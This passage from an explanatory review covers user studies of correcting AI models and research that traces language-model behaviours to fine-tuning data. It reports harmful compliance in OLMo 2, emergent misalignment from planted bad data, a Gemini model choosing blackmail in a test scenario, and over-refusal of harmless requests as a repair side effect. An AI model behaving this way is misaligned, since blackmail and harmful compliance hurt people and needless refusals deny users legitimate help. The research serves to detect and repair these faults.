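The order of the errors made little difference. The clearest effect was in the first experiment, where people who had seen most of the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on difficult images (0.19) than the other two groups did (0.24 each). In the second experiment, order had no significant effect on agreement. Overlap on images with wrong boxes was 0.68 for people who had started with the least accurate model and 0.69 and 0.70 for the other groups, but Pesenti and colleagues warn that such small differences may be noise. Order did not affect ratings of accuracy or trust in either experiment.

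An earlier study, Nourani, Roy and colleagues' *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), gave more cause for concern. According to Pesenti and colleagues' summary, people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much and made more mistakes themselves, while people who saw early errors underestimated it. Early errors had a small effect in the same direction in the box experiment. But Nourani and colleagues' participants chose which cases to inspect and couldn't correct the system. Having to place a box on every image may keep people's attention on the current case, although no experiment has isolated this effect.

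Finding a face is also much easier than judging a medical or scientific explanation. Almost anyone can do it, and the face has a definite location, whereas pathologists may disagree about whether a patch of tissue is a legitimate reason for a diagnosis. The box experiments contained no recurring flaw to discover. The biologist who examined the sugar beet heatmaps had to realise that the agar was always a wrong reason for a prediction, which takes a different skill from moving 16 misplaced boxes one at a time. No one trained a model on the corrections, so the experiments don't show how inaccurate corrections can be and still repair a model.

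### Does correcting a model raise or lower trust?

*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020) had used a similar fictitious face detector. The 153 participants reviewed 90 images in three rounds, and the detector made 18 errors. Depending on the condition, its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%. All participants judged whether each output was right. Half also had to correct the errors by deleting or drawing boxes, and the researchers told them that the system would learn from their corrections between rounds.

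The participants who made corrections trusted the system less and gave lower estimates of its accuracy, even when it improved. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that fixing an error makes it more memorable, since people spend more time on mistakes than on correct outputs. The participants may also have resented the work, because correcting was compulsory.

Smith-Renner and colleagues found the opposite for trust. In their experiments on hockey and baseball emails, people rated the classifier after either giving no feedback, correcting its labels, or naming useful words. The table shows how many agreed they would feel frustrated using the weaker of the two classifiers.

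| | No feedback | Labels | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

With the weaker classifier, explanations raised frustration and lowered trust, largely because they showed how poor the classifier was. Of the people who saw explanations, 81% said it was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who did not see them. Both kinds of feedback reduced frustration and raised trust. With the stronger classifier, explanations often reassured people, and feedback had no clear overall effect on trust. The only significant difference between groups was that people who had to name words without seeing an explanation trusted the classifier less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation.

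Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan returned to the question in July 2026 with *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*. They propose that the kind of task explains the conflict. Correcting a face box means fixing an obvious mistake, while choosing the most relevant words in a text is partly a matter of opinion and may feel more like fitting the system to the user's own way of thinking.

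Their first experiment used the face detector again, with 107 participants and a constant accuracy of 80%. It separately varied whether people corrected boxes and whether they believed that the system was learning from them, two factors that had changed together in 2020. Believing that the system was learning made no difference. People who corrected boxes thought the system had got worse over time, more so than people who only judged its outputs. The paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered both trust and estimated accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment also reused data from two of the original groups, so it is not an independent replication.

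The other two experiments used passages from history and computer science textbooks. Participants saw the five words that counted most towards a classifier's choice of subject. Some gave no feedback, some corrected the subject and rated the words, and some also listed their own words. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment, the first with 144 crowd workers and the second with 94 students.

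These results do not establish that subjectivity was responsible. The textbook experiments also differed from the face experiment in using real explanations, and no experiment varied subjectivity alone. The email study also counts against this account, since correcting labels raised trust even though whether an email is about hockey or baseball is nearly as objective as where a face is.

The wording of the questions may explain more. Smith-Renner and colleagues asked whether people *would* trust the classifier with their boss's emails, after telling those who gave feedback that it would learn from them. Honeycutt and colleagues asked whether the system performs reliably, which is about the present. Smith-Renner and colleagues also asked whether the weaker model could tell the two sports apart. People who had named words rated it lower than people who had given no feedback, much as in the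 face experiment. Correcting a model may therefore lower people's opinion of how it works now while raising their hopes for the next version, though nobody has tested this directly.

Trust should match a model's quality, so lower trust in a bad model is appropriate. Evidence that explanations and debugging help people achieve this match is mixed. In the income study, people who saw explanations rated their trust at 2.42 out of 5 for the barely trained model and 2.99 for the better one, a significantly different pattern from that of people who gave only labels. But He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) tested a debugging exercise with 234 people who were judging whether reviews were deceptive, and it improved neither their estimates of the AI's performance nor their decisions about when to rely on it.

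### Who should correct, and what to show them afterwards

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that it is safer to collect feedback from developers or domain experts than from end users, whose trust may suffer. Trust is a weak reason for this choice because the results on it conflict, but the anchoring effect is a better one. A developer can test candidates on cases with known answers, as Ghai and colleagues did, and give more weight to feedback from those who do well. Ghai and colleagues also suggest asking for a person's own judgement before showing the model's. End users remain the best source when only they know the answer, such as which folder they want an email in, but giving feedback should probably be optional for them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also suggest collecting end users' feedback in a separate survey that doesn't reveal that the explanations come from the live system, but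 this protects trust by withholding information that users might reasonably want.

After an update, people need to know what changed. In the weaker-classifier experiment, 53% of those who had given no feedback expected the model to correct an email it had already misclassified, and only 13% explained that it had nothing to learn from. In both textbook experiments, participants thought the classifier became more accurate over the three rounds, although its accuracy stayed at 80%. This included those who gave no feedback and had no reason to expect an update. Asking users whether a repaired model seems better is therefore a poor test of the repair.

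Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni recommend showing improvements as they happen. This works for a naive Bayes classifier, which can be updated immediately after each correction, but data repair usually has to wait for retraining. After retraining, the developer can report which corrections went into the new training data and show the old and new predictions for the same cases, including any that got worse.

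## Retraining experiments: tracing a language model's behaviour to its fine-tuning examples

The user studies involved small classifiers, whose predictions could be explained with a list of words. A chatbot's answer comes with no such list, and the model may have been fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers who debug these models therefore often use training data attribution, which scores how much each training example contributed to an unwanted behaviour. They change the highest-scoring examples and retrain the model.

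Developers train a chatbot in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), it learns to imitate example answers to prompts. In preference training, it learns from *preference pairs*, each of which has a prompt, an accepted response and a rejected one. Some developers add a mid-training stage before SFT, with more mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The retraining experiments mostly follow the same steps:

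1. Choose a behaviour that is stronger after a fine-tuning stage than before it.
2. Score every example used in that stage for its contribution to the behaviour.
3. Read some of the highest-scoring examples.
4. Remove the highest-scoring examples, or change their labels.
5. Retrain from the model as it was before the stage, and measure the behaviour again.
6. Do the same after removing an equal number of examples at random, since having less data may weaken the behaviour by itself.

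People choose the behaviour, read a few examples and decide what to do with the rest. Programs do nearly everything else. A language model usually judges whether the answers show the behaviour, and the correction applies to every example above a cutoff, read or unread. Checking 30,000 examples by hand would take 100 hours at 12 seconds each, the time Yao and colleagues measured for labelling one short post. The simulated annotators in the label-flipping experiments also replaced people, but they changed only wrong labels, whereas correcting everything above a cutoff also changes sound examples.

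### Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), a paper from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri studied a flaw in OLMo 2 7B that nobody had planted. The Allen Institute for AI, which made the model, released versions from before and after preference training. Both versions refused to write a message spreading false information about a competitor. When the request ended with "(no more than 50 words)", the earlier version still refused every time, but the later one complied in 95% of 100 attempts.

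To find the preference pairs responsible, the researchers compared *activations*, the internal numbers that a model computes as it processes text:

1. They had a language model write 8,000 harmful requests and added formatting instructions to them. They kept the 150 requests for which only the later model complied, and only when the instruction was present.
2. For each of these requests, they ran both models' answers through the earlier model and averaged its activations over each answer. Subtracting the average for the earlier model's answer from the average for the later model's answer gave a difference. The mean of the 150 differences is the behaviour vector **b**.
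3. For each preference pair *i*, they subtracted the average activations for the rejected response from those for the accepted one. This is the example vector **d**ᵢ.
4. They ranked the pairs by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, **b** · **d**ᵢ / (‖**b**‖ ‖**d**ᵢ‖). It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite.

A pair therefore gets a high score if its accepted response differs from its rejected one in the way the later model's harmful answers differ from refusals. As a check, the researchers added a multiple of **b** to the earlier model's activations as it answered. The model began to comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction.

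In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. In the lowest-ranked pairs this was reversed, so the data trained the model towards both behaviours. GPT-4o, rather than a person, graded responses from up to 20 language models, and the highest-graded one became the accepted response.

The dataset had 378,000 pairs. Xiao and Aranguri changed it in three ways, repeated the preference training each time, and tested the retrained models on 120 harmful requests taken from real conversations. The reductions are relative to a model retrained on the unchanged data.

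| Change to the data | Reduction in harmful compliance | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top 30,000 pairs | 63% | Slightly more refusals of harmless requests |
| Swap the labels of the top 30,000 pairs | 78% | The same, and slightly worse at mathematics |
| Remove all pairs involving four of the 20 source models | 84% | No significant change in mathematics |

Filtering had no noticeable effect on mathematics or instruction following. The main text also reports no harm from excessive refusal, but the appendix describes a slight increase after both filtering and swapping.

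The activation-based ranking did better than two alternatives when 30,000 pairs were removed. One alternative used a language model to score how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one, and the other was a gradient-based method related to influence functions. Both alternatives did better than the activation-based ranking at the smallest cut, so its advantage depends on how much data the developer is willing to remove.

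Dropping source models is a much less selective fix. If the 20 models appeared equally often and in random combinations, removing four would discard about 37% of the pairs, compared with 8% for removing the top 30,000 pairs. Each of the four rankings the researchers tried also picked a different set of four models, so the choice was unstable.

### Removing pairs or swapping their labels

Swapping has a stronger effect than removal for a reason that the training formula makes clear. OLMo 2's preference training used direct preference optimization (DPO). For each pair, let *m* be the amount by which training has raised the log probability of the accepted response, minus the same amount for the rejected response. DPO minimises

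−log σ(β*m*), where σ(*u*) = 1/(1 + e^−*u*)

and β is a constant set by the developer. Training lowers this loss by increasing *m*. Swapping the labels changes *m* to −*m*. At the start of training *m* is 0, and the pair pushes the model towards the accepted response with a gradient proportional to β/2. Removing the pair reduces this push to zero, while swapping makes it equally strong in the opposite direction. Swapping therefore changes the initial training signal by twice as much, although the extra benefit was only 15 percentage points in this experiment.

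The greater strength of swapping labels is a disadvantage when the original label was defensible. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance and the rejected response is a refusal to write it. Some people would call the poem legitimate satire, and swapping the labels would train the model to refuse such requests. One of the lowest-ranked pairs already trains the model not to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. A person could separate the clearly wrong labels from the debatable ones, then swap the labels in the first group and remove or keep the pairs in the second. The experiment did not test this approach.

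A developer can also counteract bad pairs without repeating the original training. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this through a reward model, a separate program that learns from preference pairs to score responses. They used human evaluations to choose a threshold score below which a response counted as unsatisfactory. For each such response, they searched for nearby preference pairs whose feature differences, accepted minus rejected, average to the features of the response. They then trained the reward model to make those preferences less likely and fine-tuned the chatbot on the new scores, while keeping its behaviour on other prompts close to what it was before. This is closer to swapping than to removal, because making a preference less likely means favouring the rejected response.

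### Concept Influence: a direction instead of a test example

The influence of a training example *z* depends on the choice of test case *t*. A language model can give harmful answers in many different wordings, and the influence score for one answer may reflect its incidental details. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an answer about violent revenge that also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Ordinary influence functions traced the answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food, while the paper's own method traced it to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

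The method replaces the loss on the test case with the strength of a concept. As in TCAV, a concept is a direction **v** in the model's activations, for instance from ordinary answers towards malicious ones. If **a**(*t*) stands for the activations on a test input, the strength of the concept is *f*ᵥ(*t*) = **v** · **a**(*t*). The influence of a training example on it is

−∇*f*ᵥ(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

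The last two factors are the same as in the ordinary formula. A positive value means that giving *z* more weight would strengthen the concept. Kowal and colleagues omit the minus sign, so their scores have the opposite sign.

They also derive two scores that take less compute. Replacing *H* and the terms that link activations to parameters with the identity matrix gives a score whose size depends only on **v** and on how the training example would change the activations. This is approximately the *projection difference*, **v** · [**a**(*x*, *y*) − **a**(*x*, *y*′)], where *y* is the answer in the training data and *y*′ is the answer the model would have given anyway. Xiao and Aranguri's score has much the same form, with the rejected response in place of *y*′. Leaving out *y*′ gives the *vector filter*, **v** · **a**(*x*, *y*), which ran about 20 times as fast as influence functions but can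 give a high score to an example from which the model learns nothing new.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. They made four datasets, each half harmless and half bad. The bad halves contained extreme opinions, incorrect medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each dataset and had a language model rate how "evil" the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

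Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially lowered the rating in every case, and Concept Influence outperformed ordinary influence functions throughout. Kowal and colleagues also report that the rating was about 1 after training on the whole insecure-code dataset but about 10 after training on a small subset selected by influence. The scores that need little compute worked well when the bad data resembled the test questions, but the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics mistakes, presumably because the activations for a wrong sum do not look malicious.

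The test on real data used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, 2–3% of them toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an evil rating of 0.8. The evil ratings were very low to begin with, and some of the improvement may come from using less data, since the rating rose with the amount of training. The full Concept Influence method did slightly worse than ordinary influence functions on the smallest subsets, though the difference was within the margin of error. It did better once the subset exceeded 10%.

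### When targeted removal does no better than random removal

Rosser and Lee (2026) expected filtering to work on ordinary chatbot habits, and it mostly did not. They started from the mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B and fine-tuned it on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the official SFT data. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. They chose seven behaviours that were stronger after fine-tuning:

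- using bold type and other formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal politics
- favouring the positions of the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing risky requests and redirecting the user

They scored the examples with influence functions, with a language model as judge, with versions of Xiao and Aranguri's activation method, and with a probe. The probe is a logistic regression on activations, trained to separate artificial answers that show the behaviour strongly from ones that show the opposite. They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of examples, retrained the model, and asked each new model 100 questions per behaviour.

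None of the methods did much better than random removal on most behaviours. For instance, only about 50 of the 25,000 examples (0.2%) paired "valid" with a word such as "feelings", yet removing the 2,500 highest-ranked examples did not make the model use the phrase about valid feelings less. The probe appeared to reduce mentions of ethical frameworks, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and resembled the mid-trained model on every other behaviour as well.

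Refusal was the exception. Removing the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest clearly reduced it. Rosser and Lee also ran the test in reverse, adding the top 25% of refusal examples to a model trained only on coding problems. Refusals returned, to a higher level than in the model retrained without the top 10% of examples.

Poor scoring methods could have explained the failures, so Rosser and Lee tested the methods on a dataset they made by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. They removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and measured emergent misalignment.

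| How they chose the 6,000 examples | Share of bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | – | 18.72% |
| At random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Influence functions | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| True source of each example | 100% | 0.00% |

Three of the four methods clearly did better than random removal. The activation method left half the rate that influence functions did, even though it removed slightly less of the bad advice, so it matters which bad examples remain as well as how many.

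But planted data makes an easy test. Half of the examples were bad, the two halves came from different sources, and the researchers removed exactly as many examples as they had planted. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, ran a similar test with a much smaller proportion of planted examples. On three models, at least 99% of the ten examples that their activation-based method ranked highest were planted harmful ones, compared with under 4% for ordinary influence functions. Such results show that a method can find a group of examples that differs from the rest of the data, but the examples behind a natural habit may not form a recognisable group.

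### Taught during fine-tuning, or already there?

Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for their negative result. The first is that fine-tuning teaches the behaviours, but through faint signals spread over all the data, so no part that could be removed is responsible. The second is that the mid-trained model has already learned the behaviours as parts of an assistant *persona*, a set of traits that tend to occur together. Fine-tuning on almost any answers from an assistant then makes the model adopt the persona, including traits those answers never show.

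They tested these ideas by fine-tuning the mid-trained model only on coding problems, and separately only on reasoning and science problems. The resulting models still presented both sides of questions and leaned liberal. They used bold type and validated feelings less than after ordinary fine-tuning, and refused no more often than before fine-tuning. Coding problems contain hardly any politics, so the model probably didn't learn its political leaning from explicit examples. But the experiment doesn't rule out the first explanation, because the style of the coding answers could carry a faint signal.

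Other evidence favours the second explanation for most of the behaviours. OLMo 3's mid-training data included an earlier collection of assistant conversations, and its SFT data reused some of them. When the researchers cut off the official SFT model's answers just before a behaviour appeared and had the mid-trained model continue them, it usually produced the behaviour too. The exceptions were refusal and the validation of feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. Removal worked for only one of these two, so the second explanation can't account for every case.

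Rosser and Lee then repeated part of the experiment on OLMo 3 as it was before mid-training. If mid-training had supplied the persona, filtering should work better on this earlier version. It worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings at 10% removal, but less well than one would expect for such a rare phrase. Training on a single subject also produced weaker assistant habits than it had after mid-training. Kowal and colleagues had avoided the same problem in their test on real conversations by choosing Qwen2 over Qwen2.5, which was already good at following instructions before fine-tuning.

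Removing every bold marker from the training answers also failed, and the retrained model used bold type as often as before. This result needs replication. It is the most surprising one, since the model was learning to imitate answers without any bold type.

### Replacing the answers instead of dropping the prompts

Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026) reports a case in which replacement worked and removal did not. The team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from OLMo's SFT data. When the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it chose blackmail in a contrived test scenario. Neither behaviour persisted when the team used OLMo's original answers, which other companies' models had written.

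The researchers then looked for the prompts that caused the confusion about dates. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Using OLMo's answers for these prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the confusion, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play. When the obvious examples are dropped, the model seems to learn the behaviour from milder examples elsewhere in the data, whereas a replacement answer shows it what to do instead.

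Counterexamples work the same way, and so does swapping the labels of preference pairs. The failed removal of bold markers changed one feature of each answer and kept everything else that might suggest the persona, while Google DeepMind replaced the whole answer. That difference may explain the opposite results, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of replacement on the same behaviour.

Google DeepMind also explains why attribution can fail even when its scores are accurate. Attribution methods estimate the effect of removing a few examples. If any large enough part of the data would produce the behaviour, removing a few examples has no effect, so an accurate score for each example is close to zero.

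In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) measured this redundancy. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, with no harmless data, and repeated each condition with 12 combinations of starting values and data order. After training, about 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Removing the most influential 20% of the examples lowered this to 40%, while removing a random 20% barely changed it. Training on a random 5% of the data produced roughly the full effect.

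The ranking was still informative. Removing the *least* influential 20% raised the rate to almost 55%, and models trained on higher-ranked tenths of the data tended to be more misaligned. Influence scores from one model were also less useful for filtering another model's data, so a developer can't rely on a list of harmful examples compiled for a different model. Even a correct ranking may be of little use for repair if the examples below the cutoff can produce the behaviour by themselves.

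### Why one team succeeded and the other mostly failed

Xiao and Aranguri removed pairs that taught compliance, and their model refused harmful requests more often. Rosser and Lee's model refused less after they removed examples that taught refusal, so both teams could control refusal through the training data. Rosser and Lee's failures were on behaviours that Xiao and Aranguri did not test, so the results conflict less than they first appear to.

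The training stage could still contribute to the difference. The two responses in a preference pair answer the same prompt, so subtracting one response's activations from the other's cancels much of what they share, such as topic and language. An SFT example has only one answer, so its activations mix the behaviour with everything else. But stage can't be the whole explanation, because filtering also worked in SFT on refusal and on planted data. Preference training doesn't guarantee success either. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) reviews preference data by concept before training, and its repairs only partly reduced a model's tendency to invent web links.

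Fine-tuning data is worth tracing because dangerous behaviour may originate there. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most of the safety-relevant properties examined in Gemini come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), rather than from later stages such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own attempts. The researchers do not extend this finding to other model families. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) describes attribution in reinforcement learning as largely untested. In its experiment with a planted trigger, the fluency of an attempt could act as a proxy for the planted behaviour once training had saturated, so a method that seemed to locate the behaviour might only have been picking out fluent text.

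Whether removing training examples eliminates a behaviour depends more on the breadth of its causes than on the breadth of the behaviour itself. Emergent misalignment affects answers on all sorts of topics, yet removing all the planted advice eliminates it. Filtering hardly affected the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid, even though this is a single phrase. Removal works when a limited set of examples teaches the behaviour, the ranking finds nearly all of them, and neither the remaining data nor the earlier model is another source of it. Refusal seems to meet these conditions in OLMo. A developer can check the last condition with little compute, before scoring any data, by fine-tuning on an unrelated subject and seeing whether the behaviour still appears.

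The reduced setup probably hid some smaller effects. Rosser and Lee's fine-tuned model gave a usable assistant-like answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the official SFT model. With 100 questions per behaviour, two models that each show it about half the time can easily differ by 14 percentage points by chance. This setup could not have detected the five-point reduction that Paulo and colleagues found by averaging 12 training runs. Rosser and Lee's judge was also a poor match for some behaviours, because they instructed it to look for deference and uncritical compliance in every case, even when the behaviour was the use of bold type.

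Given these weaknesses, filtering might still help modestly on the full SFT data, where nobody has repeated the test. But the coding-only models still acquired most of the habits, and that result did not depend on any ranking.

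## Retraining experiments: reviewing preference data by concept before training

A developer can trace a behaviour to its training examples only after someone has noticed it. The alternative is to inspect the data before training. Dolci, the open preference dataset behind the OLMo 3 models, has about 260,000 pairs, and reading them at 12 seconds each would take almost 870 hours. But many pairs differ in the same ways. For example, one response refuses and the other complies, or one uses bullet points and the other prose. If a program can list these differences, a person can judge each difference once, and the developer can apply that verdict to every pair with the same difference.

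### Splitting activations into features

The program that makes the list is usually a *sparse autoencoder*. Any single number among a language model's activations tends to respond to several unrelated things, so people learn little from looking at it. A sparse autoencoder learns to rewrite the activations **x** as a sum of a few parts:

**x̂** = **b** + *f*₁**v**₁ + *f*₂**v**₂ + … + *f*ₘ**v**ₘ

Here **b** is a constant and each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction of length one. The number *f*ᵢ, which is never negative, measures how strongly the text shows whatever that direction represents. A direction and its number together make up a *feature*. There are usually many more features than activations, but nearly all the *f*ᵢ are zero for any given piece of text. Training minimises

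‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. Some versions drop the second term and keep only the few largest *f*ᵢ.

TCAV requires the user to name a concept and collect examples of it, whereas an autoencoder finds features without such guidance and can therefore reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Typically, a language model then labels each feature by reading the passages that activate it most and describing what they have in common, for example "refuses the user's request".

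### SHIFT: switching off irrelevant features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used these features to repair a classifier, with a method called SHIFT. The classifier used the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The classifier's training data contained only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender, a false clue, predicted profession perfectly in training.

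The researchers estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's accuracy, and found 67 features that mattered. They looked at the passages that activated each one and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including features that promote language associated with women, and switched them off. The table shows how often the classifier's predictions matched people's profession and gender in a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

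| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features switched off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After the repair, the predictions were almost useless for inferring gender, which guessing would get right 50% of the time. In FIND, people had also switched off a network's internal features, but some features responded to both a real clue and a false one. The autoencoder's features separated the two much better. Marks and colleagues also tried judging individual neurons instead of these features, but could interpret almost none of them.

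The judges' selection and one that used gender labels both gave 88.5% accuracy on profession. However, the judges were the researchers who had created the bias, so they knew what to look for. SHIFT also leaves the flaw in the training data. Later methods use similar judgements to change the data or the training.

### Relabelling pairs that share a feature

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, look for the features that distinguish the two responses in a preference pair. They use text embeddings, lists of numbers that a separate model computes to represent a text's meaning, so they don't need the activations of the model in training. Their method has four steps:

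1. Subtract one response's embedding from the other's, and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. It has only 32 features, about four of them active for a typical pair. Unlike the features above, these can be negative, which means that the second response shows more of the feature.
2. Have a language model describe what distinguishes the responses in five pairs with large values of a feature. Repeat this with other pairs to get five candidate descriptions.
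3. Have another language model read each description and decide which response it fits better in 300 other pairs. Keep the description whose verdicts correlate best with the feature, and discard the feature if even that correlation is not statistically significant.
4. Estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant.

On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed the test in step 3. The first three steps don't use the preference labels, so a developer can find out what a dataset is able to measure before paying anyone to compare responses.

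The researchers applied the method to seven datasets. In data from LMArena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, an older collection of human comparisons, engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered that chance by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would be training the model on contradictory preferences.

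The features can also reveal spurious correlations. In the Community Alignment dataset, emphasising environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggested that these responses lost because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on this data could learn to avoid the subject even when a user asks about it.

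Movva and colleagues then repaired the LMArena data. In the pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request and the other often contained unsafe content. Voters had overwhelmingly chosen the less safe response. The researchers swapped the labels of 1,000 of these pairs and trained a reward model on the repaired data. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other questions, which included mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the margin of error.

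The researchers therefore had to judge only one feature to swap 1,000 labels. But the repaired reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong, and the researchers did not train a chatbot with it. Voters also preferred the unsafe answers, so the original labels were not mistakes like a flipped label on a spam email. Swapping them replaces the voters' preference with the developer's.

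On average, 32 features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance in predicting people's choices, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. A reviewer relying on the features for that dataset would miss most of what a reward model can learn from it. Three machine-learning researchers from outside the team rated 47 of the most predictive features. They found all 47 interpretable and 41 helpful for understanding what people prefer, but their task did not include finding faults.

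### From 260,000 pairs to 814 concepts

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the paper behind Goodfire's predictive data debugging, use the activations of the model they are about to train. They then train it to check their predictions. In the main experiments, the model was Llama-3.1-8B, which they had already fine-tuned on Dolci's example answers. They reviewed Dolci's preference pairs as follows:

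1. Run the model on both responses in each pair, and record which of about 65,000 features are active.
2. Group the features that tend to be active together, since many single features are too narrow to be worth judging. This gave 814 concepts.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 groups according to the concepts that appear in either response, ignoring which response is the accepted one.
4. For each concept and group, measure how much more the accepted responses show the concept than the rejected ones do, and subtract the same figure for the rest of the dataset.
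5. Discard any result that has opposite signs in two halves of the data. Rank the others and display them with example pairs and labels written by a language model.
6. Have a person decide which concepts the model should not learn, or should learn more strongly.
7. Change the data or the training accordingly.

The measure in step 4 starts with a score for each pair. For a concept made up of |*T*| features, the score is

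*u* = (1/|*T*|) Σ (*c*ᵍ − *r*ᵍ)

where *c*ᵍ is 1 if feature *g* is active on more than 1% of the accepted response's tokens (words or parts of words) and 0 otherwise, and *r*ᵍ is the same for the rejected response. Suppose a refusal concept has ten features, and six of them are active only in the rejected response. Then *u* is −0.6. If this is the average for a group of dangerous requests and the average elsewhere is zero, the method predicts that training on the group will make the model less likely to refuse.

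Subtracting the average for the rest of the data corrects for general differences between accepted and rejected responses. If accepted responses are usually longer, for example, they will tend to show more of most concepts. Ignoring the preference labels in step 3 avoids circularity, because groups formed by comparing accepted with rejected responses would show a difference between the two by construction.

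A second version of the analysis groups the pairs by their prompts. It can distinguish data that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests from data that trains it to refuse harmless ones.

To test the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on the pairs with DPO and compared how it answered Dolci prompts before and after. The predicted changes accounted for 90% of the variation in the observed changes across concepts (*R*² = 0.9). For the version that groups pairs by prompt, the figure was 58%. Many of those groups contain only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably.

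The 90% figure is strong evidence that the features capture what preference training teaches, at least on prompts like those in the training data. But the calculation uses only the features' activity, so the figure would be the same even if every label were wrong.

### Which faults the repairs fixed

The review found groups of pairs in which the accepted response complied with a harmful request, often one presented as fiction, and the rejected response refused. Preference training made all four models tested, which had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, refuse fewer harmful requests. Goodfire traced part of this drop in refusals to individual pairs. According to Ai2 (2026), the institute that created Dolci and OLMo, tracing it required public access to the preference pairs, the intermediate models and the training recipes.

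The most successful repair was *reward shaping*, which subtracts a multiple of an unwanted concept's score from the reward. For DPO, this amounts to minimising

−log σ(β*m* + λΔ*s*)

where Δ*s* is the accepted response's score for the concept minus the rejected response's, and λ sets the strength of the correction. When the accepted response shows more of the unwanted concept, the added term lowers the loss in advance, so the pair pushes the model less. With λΔ*s* = 2, the initial push falls from 0.5β to 0.12β. However large λ is, the push never reverses, as it does when a developer swaps the labels. A negative λ strengthens a wanted concept such as refusal.

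Reward shaping, which changes the training objective rather than the data, was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. It also kept much of the improvement in general ability from preference training. Filtering out the harmful pairs could only stop the model from learning from them, whereas reward shaping could also make it refuse more. Bhalla and colleagues did not try swapping labels, which had worked for Movva and colleagues.

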